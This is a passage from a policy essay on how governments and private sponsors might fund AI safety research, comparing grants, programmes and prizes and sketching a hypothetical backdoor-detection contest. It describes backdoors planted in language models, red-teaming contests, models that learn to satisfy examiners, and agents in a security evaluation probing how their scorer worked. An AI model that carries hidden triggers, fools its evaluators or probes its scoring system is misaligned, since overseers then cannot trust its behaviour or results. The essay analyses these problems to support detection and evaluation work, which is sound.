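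The second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, covers only interpretability. It would make interpretability a priority in OSTP's strategic plan so that agencies request money for it. The memo suggests funding the research through a mix of grants, prizes, tax credits and advance purchase commitments. It also recommends research agreements with AI companies and a preference for interpretable systems when agencies buy AI for high-stakes uses.

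The purchasing preference is attractive because it could influence companies without requiring a large research budget. An agency comparing two systems would count the risk of not understanding one of them as part of its cost. To do so fairly, it would need a measure of interpretability, and the memo concedes that ranking systems this way may be premature. Without one, a company could win the preference with impressive explanations that do not reflect what its model is doing. Research grants are less vulnerable to this problem, and some could pay for developing the measure.

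### The companies have the models

The most obvious argument against a federal role is that AI companies have the largest models, the computing power to study them and many of the best researchers. The companies also have commercial reasons to fix some safety problems, because customers don't want unreliable systems.

Matthew Marge, who runs AI Forge, argues in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) that neither companies nor universities can do the work alone, because companies have the scale and universities have people who can spend years on a basic problem. The programme tries to combine them, but in August its website listed only government sponsors and universities as participants. DARPA tells companies that taking part will improve their standing with national security agencies and give them access to academic talent. If that does not persuade them to join, university teams may end up with the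 same models that any paying customer can use.

Some evidence suggests that companies will share more than that with the government. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported completing more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often gave CAISI versions with fewer safeguards so that testers could see what the models were capable of. But these agreements are for testing by government staff and may not help a university team that wants to examine a model's internal workings.

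The companies' advantage is also a reason for public funding. A company can decide not to publish research that makes its product look unsafe, and it has little reason to pay for a method that mostly helps its rivals. Kraprayoon expects companies to neglect failures that arise when many firms' AI agents interact, because it's unclear who would be liable. Public money is most useful for problems like these, and less useful for studies a company would have paid for a few months later.

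### Can the government be a steady funder?

The argument from unstable budgets is harder to answer. Congress rejected most of the President's proposed 2026 cut to NSF, but a researcher deciding whether to move into AI safety has to consider that Congress may not reject the next one.

CAISI has had an even less settled year. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior officials will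 answer to the director of OSTP and the national cyber director. Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more money and attention.

The law behind the nanotechnology initiative survived several changes of president. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorise a centre much like CAISI, but the bill did not become law. The following year the Commerce Secretary restructured and renamed the existing centre and gave it new duties.

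AI Forge's short projects offer some protection against all this, because a one-year project needs only one year's money and a budget cut would be less likely to stop it halfway through. The programme has still been slow. If the first teams start in January 2027, they will demonstrate their results in early 2028, two and a half years after the Action Plan asked for the research. One-year awards are also a poor way to train new researchers, since a doctorate takes about five years and a professor can't use a one-year award to promise a student a salary beyond the first year.

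## Which AI safety problems suit a prize and which suit a programme

The two prize bills in Congress name broad subjects, such as interpretability, and leave agencies to choose the problems. The choice of problem probably matters more than the amount of prize money. A prize suits a problem like finding a flaw planted in a model, because the organisers know the answer. It is very poorly suited to showing that a system more capable than its examiners is safe, because nobody can check the winning entry. Most safety research falls between these two cases, and private funders have been running prizes on it since 2017.

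### What private safety prizes produced

The early contests were small and rewarded ideas. In late 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano offered $5,000 for work on AI alignment. They received more than 40 entries and paid $15,000 to six winners, according to *AI alignment prize winners and next round*.

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that ran a larger contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it has worked out. Suppose a model guards a diamond while its owners watch it through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners want a model that reports the theft, but training could instead produce one that reports what it predicts they would believe after watching the video. The two models give the same answers whenever the owners can see the truth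 for themselves, so the owners can't tell from those answers which one they have.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the contest's first round, and eight of the entrants shared $70,000. By the end, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. The quality of the proposals surprised its staff, but they had already considered most of the approaches. They also admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards. A proposal only had to survive the counterexamples listed so far to win, and none solved the problem. The center later made a formal mathematical question central to its work on the subject.

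The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people for finding failures instead of solutions. Entrants had to find tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value, and larger models more often used the original value. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes two precautions against gaming. The organisers tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could tailor a task to the quirks of public ones. They also paid people to answer a sample of each task's questions, because an entrant could make any good model look bad by marking correct answers as wrong.

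The prize fund was $250,000, but the organisers paid only 11 third prizes of $5,000 from 99 submissions, because no entry met the standard for a larger one. Their caution looks wise given later results. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the downward trend reversed on still larger models for six of the 11 tasks, and that putting one worked example in the prompt removed it in all 11. The tasks were still useful, because researchers learned from them that trends in small models may not continue in large ones.

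SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety ran from March 2024 to April 2025, paid $250,000 for eight new safety tests out of nearly 100 submissions. It has the clearest record of later use. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the American and British government testing institutes and Anthropic have all used one winner, Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. But the contest may not have caused much of this work. Another winner, AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, had already appeared at a major conference in 2024, as its co-developer Invariant Labs notes, so it would probably exist without the prize.

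Companies have since run larger contests in which entrants attack or defend a model. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for finding new weaknesses in a model whose weights anyone can download, Infosecurity Magazine reported. More than 5,900 people took part and submitted over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich research centre MCML.

In Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge, some university teams built automated attackers and others defended an AI coding assistant. The winning defenders received $250,000. Every team also received $250,000 in sponsorship plus cloud credits, and defenders lost marks for refusing harmless requests, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Without that penalty, a defender could have won by refusing everything. The defenders all started from a small model that Amazon had built for the contest, according to UC Santa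 Barbara, so they did not need access to a frontier model.

### Four problems tested against the conditions

| Problem | Can judges check success? | How entrants might game it | Who can enter without a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a planted flaw | Yes, against a sealed answer | Flag every model, or look for signs of retraining | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes, by computer | Exploit a loophole in the statement | Anyone |
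| Explaining behaviour well enough to predict it | Partly | Predict well without explaining anything | Anyone, if the organisers supply models |
| Showing that a more capable system is safe | No | Persuade the judges | Almost nobody |

**Finding a planted flaw.** A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three models, with about $50,000 in prizes. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that entrants got the full weights and could inspect the models' internal activity online. They also got a much smaller warm-up model.

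Jane Street's results, as reported by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, show that about 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved one of the large models, but nobody fully solved the other two. The problem therefore seems hard but not hopeless, and economic theory favours a prize for such problems.

The contest also showed that organisers need a sealed answer, because an entrant who finds strange behaviour has not necessarily found the backdoor. One model repeatably wrote less secure password code when tushard told it that the year was 2025, but not when the year was 2026. This had nothing to do with the planted trigger, which was a starting position for a mathematical game. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three models, but Jane Street's count contradicts this. The warm-up model surprised even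 the organisers, because it often reacted to any mention of pi, although its planted trigger was only the first 15 digits.

Publishing the weights did not give all entrants equal access to the models. Each large model had 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary person to run, as one entrant complained in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. To give entrants equal access, a sponsor has to use smaller models or lend them computers.

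**Proving a theorem.** A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the sponsor states the theorem in that language, the program can check thousands of entries at almost no cost. Competitors also don't need access to an AI model.

The weak point of a prize for a mathematical proof is the formal statement to be proved. Suppose a sponsor wants a proof that a certain test catches every backdoor in a class of small networks. If the sponsor's formal definition of a backdoor accidentally excludes all of them, the theorem is trivially true, and the first person to notice wins the prize. The sponsor should publish the statement a month or two before the contest opens and pay small rewards to people who find loopholes in it.

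A prize may also be an expensive way to buy a proof. In February 2026 mathematicians gave AI companies and the public a week to try ten problems whose solutions they had not published. Harvard FAS reports that AI systems solved at least six. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) reports that by August, papers produced almost entirely by AI and good enough for leading conferences in theoretical computer science were becoming more frequent. A sponsor should spend a few thousand dollars running the best models on its theorem before offering a million-dollar prize. Often the hard part will be finding a theorem that would make real systems safer, and a grant is better than a prize for that.

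**Explaining behaviour well enough to predict it.** The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* of 2026 turns part of this problem into a contest. Entrants write software that examines a model answering an olympiad mathematics problem and decides whether the model is reasoning robustly or relying on a superficial pattern. The organisers know the answer because they altered the problems and saw which models failed. They score entries on hidden problems, give the entries no internet access, and offer teams up to 128 advanced AI chips. Entries closed in October, and the results workshop is on December 11.

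A program can predict a model's answers well without explaining them, for example by learning to recognise which model it is looking at. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, addressed this risk in a 2026 call for grant proposals by asking for methods that beat those with no access to a model's weights. A prize could use the same test. If simple statistical guessing predicts 85% of a model's answers and an entry predicts 88%, the judges should reward the three extra percentage points. They should also test entries on kinds of models and questions that were missing from the practice data.

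A prize for prediction should not specify the method. OscarD (2026) warns in *AI safety prizes* that interpretability may change direction within a year and make such a prize outdated. OscarD's example is the declining interest in sparse autoencoders, once a leading technique for breaking a model's activity into readable parts. Prizes suit narrow predictions, but grants are a better way to fund the search for better kinds of explanation.

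**Showing that a more capable system is safe.** As in the stolen diamond example, a safe system and one that has learned to produce whatever satisfies its examiners could pass the same tests. A prize would worsen this problem by paying entrants to convince the judges. A mistaken award could also do more harm than wasting the prize money, because a company might rely on it when deciding to release the system.

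OscarD considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable only when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that alignment is solved. But he expects progress to come in many small steps and doubts that one big prize at the end is the best approach. In a more practical contest, entrants with a fixed computing budget would use a weak model to detect harmful actions by a stronger one that the organisers had trained to misbehave. The judges could check the results because they would know which actions were harmful. Whether the method would still work on a system more capable than any human is a question better suited to a programme, because researchers need the freedom to change their approach as they learn.

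OscarD's favourite candidate for a prize is hardware that can verify how a data centre is using its chips, because engineers can specify in detail what it must do. He suggests an advance commitment to buy a set number of devices. This is plausible but untested. Kudymowa and colleagues found that nobody had yet used such a commitment to induce research, and that the best-known one expanded the supply of an existing vaccine.

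### A workable prize for finding backdoors

The following contest is hypothetical, but most of its parts come from real ones. Each team submits a program that receives a language model's weights, reports whether the model has a backdoor, and tries to recover the trigger. The program runs without internet access and gets a fixed amount of computing time per model.

The organisers prepare a hidden test of 120 models and plant backdoors in half of them. They retrain the other half on harmless data so that signs of retraining don't reveal which models have backdoors. They plant the backdoors only after teams have handed in their programs, so nobody can obtain the answers early. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, describes the same precaution in a contest for AI programmers. At least a third of the backdoors use planting methods the teams have not seen. Each backdoor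 must work on 95% of attempts with the trigger and on fewer than 1% without it, including attempts with inputs that nearly match the trigger. This check would have caught the pi problem.

Before scoring begins, the organisers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which would expose any later change. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a small company contest, used a similar commitment and included five decoy models.

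A team earns 3 points for finding a trigger that produces the planted behaviour and 1 point for correctly flagging a model without finding its trigger. It loses 2 points for flagging a clean model. A team that flagged all 120 models without finding any triggers would gain 60 points and lose 120, for a score of −60. Guessing is worthwhile only when the team is more than two-thirds sure that a model has a planted behaviour.

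Recovering a trigger earns more than flagging a model because flags alone would be of little use outside the contest. Suppose a program flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. In the test, 54 of its 57 flags would be right. But if only one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would produce about 5,100 flags, of which only 90 would be right. With a recovered trigger, an engineer can try it and see what it does.

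**Stages and purse.** The purse is $5 million, half of what the bill for Homeland Security prizes would authorise, according to congress.wiki.

| Stage | Month | Requirement | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 3 | A short plan and a program that runs on practice models | 20 of $50,000 |
| Semifinal | 9 | Best scores on a first hidden test | 8 of $150,000 |
| Final | 18 | Best scores on a new test with some larger models | $1 million, $500,000 and $300,000 |
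| Planting | 9 and 18 | Valid backdoors that the fewest teams find | $500,000 in total |
| Adoption | 24 | A maintained tool that outside testers use | $500,000 in total |

Semifinalists must publish their code to collect their prizes. The semifinal also lets the organisers adjust the difficulty. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* says the firm got the difficulty of an earlier puzzle right "mostly by luck".

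Preparing the models would be affordable. Jane Street reportedly used 20,000 hours of chip time on its three large models, about 6,700 hours each. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $20,000 per model, so a final with 12 models of that size would need about $240,000. The other models could be much smaller.

A computer calculates the scores. Five judges with no ties to any team approve the backdoors beforehand, investigate suspected cheating and question the finalists about their methods. The organisers also enter published scanners, such as the one in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and co-authors, Berkman Klein Center, 2026). A team that can't beat these scanners wins nothing.

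The main weakness is that planted backdoors may be easier to find than those of a skilled attacker, or quite unlike the faults that arise by accident in training. Prizes for planting backdoors help only with the first problem. A team could still win this contest with a tool that gives no evidence of whether an ordinary model is honest.

### When the contestants use AI

Capable AI reduces the effort needed to produce contest entries. OpenAI recently ran an eight-week contest to train the best language model within tight limits on size and time. It received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, most of whom mentioned using AI coding agents, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The agents helped people test speculative ideas and made it easier to take part. But many entries were small changes to the leading ones, and when an entry that broke the rules scored well,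 other agents copied it. At times hundreds of entries arrived in a day, so OpenAI built an AI tool to choose which ones its staff should examine.

Academic conferences have the same problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reports in *Explaining the New Policies* that it received about 800 submissions for 2025 and 2026. This almost certainly means 800 each year, because the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 after submissions to two similar conferences rose by 50% and 66%. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

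Judges' time becomes scarce as the number of entries grows. If an expert needs three hours per entry, 100 entries take 300 hours, but 2,000 take 6,000, or about three years of full-time work. Many of the extra entries will also come from the same few AI models, so they will resemble one another and add less than independent attempts would.

STOC now allows each author five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. A prize could also require a video, at least from finalists. It should be more careful about limiting entries from newcomers, since attracting them is one of the main reasons to hold a prize. However, one entry is enough for an outsider with one good idea.

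AI could also do some of the judging. OscarD argues that sponsors who pay later may be able to use better AI to evaluate the results, saving scarce experts' time. But entrants might then try to fool the AI judge. AI agents that attacked the Hugging Face platform during a security evaluation in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Organisers should therefore keep the scoring system on separate computers and assume that entrants' agents will look for it.

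Prizes for machine-checked proofs and recovered triggers work well under these conditions, because a computer can reject a thousand bad entries with little effort. Prizes for essays and research proposals do not, because people must judge the entries. The Alignment Research Center's judges struggled to be consistent with 197 proposals, and a similar contest today might attract thousands. Sponsors will be tempted to favour problems that a computer can judge, even when other problems matter more.

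### What a programme can provide

The better contests depended on work funded in advance. Jane Street trained the backdoored models, Amazon built a model for its defenders, and the Fields Model Initiative packaged thousands of models for entrants to study. Competitors have little reason to build these resources for one another. A programme can pay for computing time, test collections and shared models with known flaws, much as the BRAIN Initiative paid for probes and software.

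A programme can also train people. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists among its output a benchmark for methods of overseeing more capable systems and a study of models trained to write insecure code when a trigger was present. The models became misaligned more generally, but only with the trigger. Without open-ended research like this, a prize designer would not have known to test for the problem.

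Steady funding is harder to find. Schmidt Sciences offered interpretability grants of $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, with computing time also available. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has awarded 60 alignment grants and puts total support for the research at £27 million. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that the institute expects to offer other academic grants and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, so a researcher can't plan a laboratory around this funding.

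A long plan might still be too slow. The Federation of American Scientists memo on interpretability cites a company estimate that reliably understanding models' internal workings could take five to ten years, and forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. The Inverse Scaling results show how quickly a finding can become outdated. A ten-year list of experiments would therefore be a mistake, but people, computers and agreements for access to models stay useful when the questions change. An agency with $20 million a year could commit $14 million a year to these for five years, and reassign the other $6 million every six or twelve months to the problems that then looked most urgent.

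AI may also take over much of the research, which would weaken the case for training people. For now, though, AI seems to strengthen that case. When AI can produce a thousand candidate solutions, people still have to choose the problem, write the test and notice when a high score is meaningless, and few can do that well.

### Could safety money speed up AI?

Research that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful or easier to sell. The Fields Model Initiative hopes that its interpretability contest will "accelerate progress in future AIMO years and in AI as a whole". At least four of SafeBench's eight winning benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous, such as exploiting flaws in real websites or correcting errors in biological laboratory protocols. Developers can use these benchmarks to find dangerous abilities, but they can also train models to score well on them.

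A $250,000 prize could speed up the AI industry through the ideas it produces, because a single good method can spread to every company within months. The money alone is too little to make a noticeable difference to an industry that spends billions.

A better reply is that the overlap between safety and capabilities research varies by problem, so sponsors can choose problems where it is small. A tool that recovers backdoor triggers does little to make a model more capable, whereas a method that makes its mathematical reasoning more reliable clearly does. Companies would pay for the second anyway, which is another reason for public funders to leave it alone. Sponsors can also keep dangerous test questions private and share them only with government testers and developers. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check, which is worth accepting for biology but probably not for most interpretability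 work.

Greater reliability may also lead companies and agencies to use AI in riskier settings. Supporters of federal interpretability research count this as a benefit, which it is if the systems really are safer. But a method that only makes them look safer could do net harm, so an agency should test most strictly the methods it most hopes to use.

### Is there anything to aim at?

Apollo's managers could tell when they had succeeded, but nobody can name an equivalent moment for AI safety. A system that passes every test today may fail when its abilities or users change. Critics can fairly say that a safety moonshot would resemble the Cancer Moonshot of 2016, whose goal nobody could measure.

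The lack of an end point is a strong argument against one enormous prize but a weaker one against a programme, because agencies fund plenty of useful research that never finishes. A safety programme would still need interim goals that outsiders can check. It might aim to recover the triggers of 80% of newly planted backdoors within three years, or to predict a model's failures better than any method that ignores its internal workings. An independent group would have to write new tests every year, since developers will train on the old ones.

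Officials might come to treat such targets as proof of safety, especially if a company's product depended on the result. The targets would measure progress on only parts of the problem, and meeting all of them would still not show that a system more capable than its examiners is safe. Missing them would still be useful evidence, because if researchers can't find flaws that their own colleagues planted, nobody should trust them to find naturally occurring ones.
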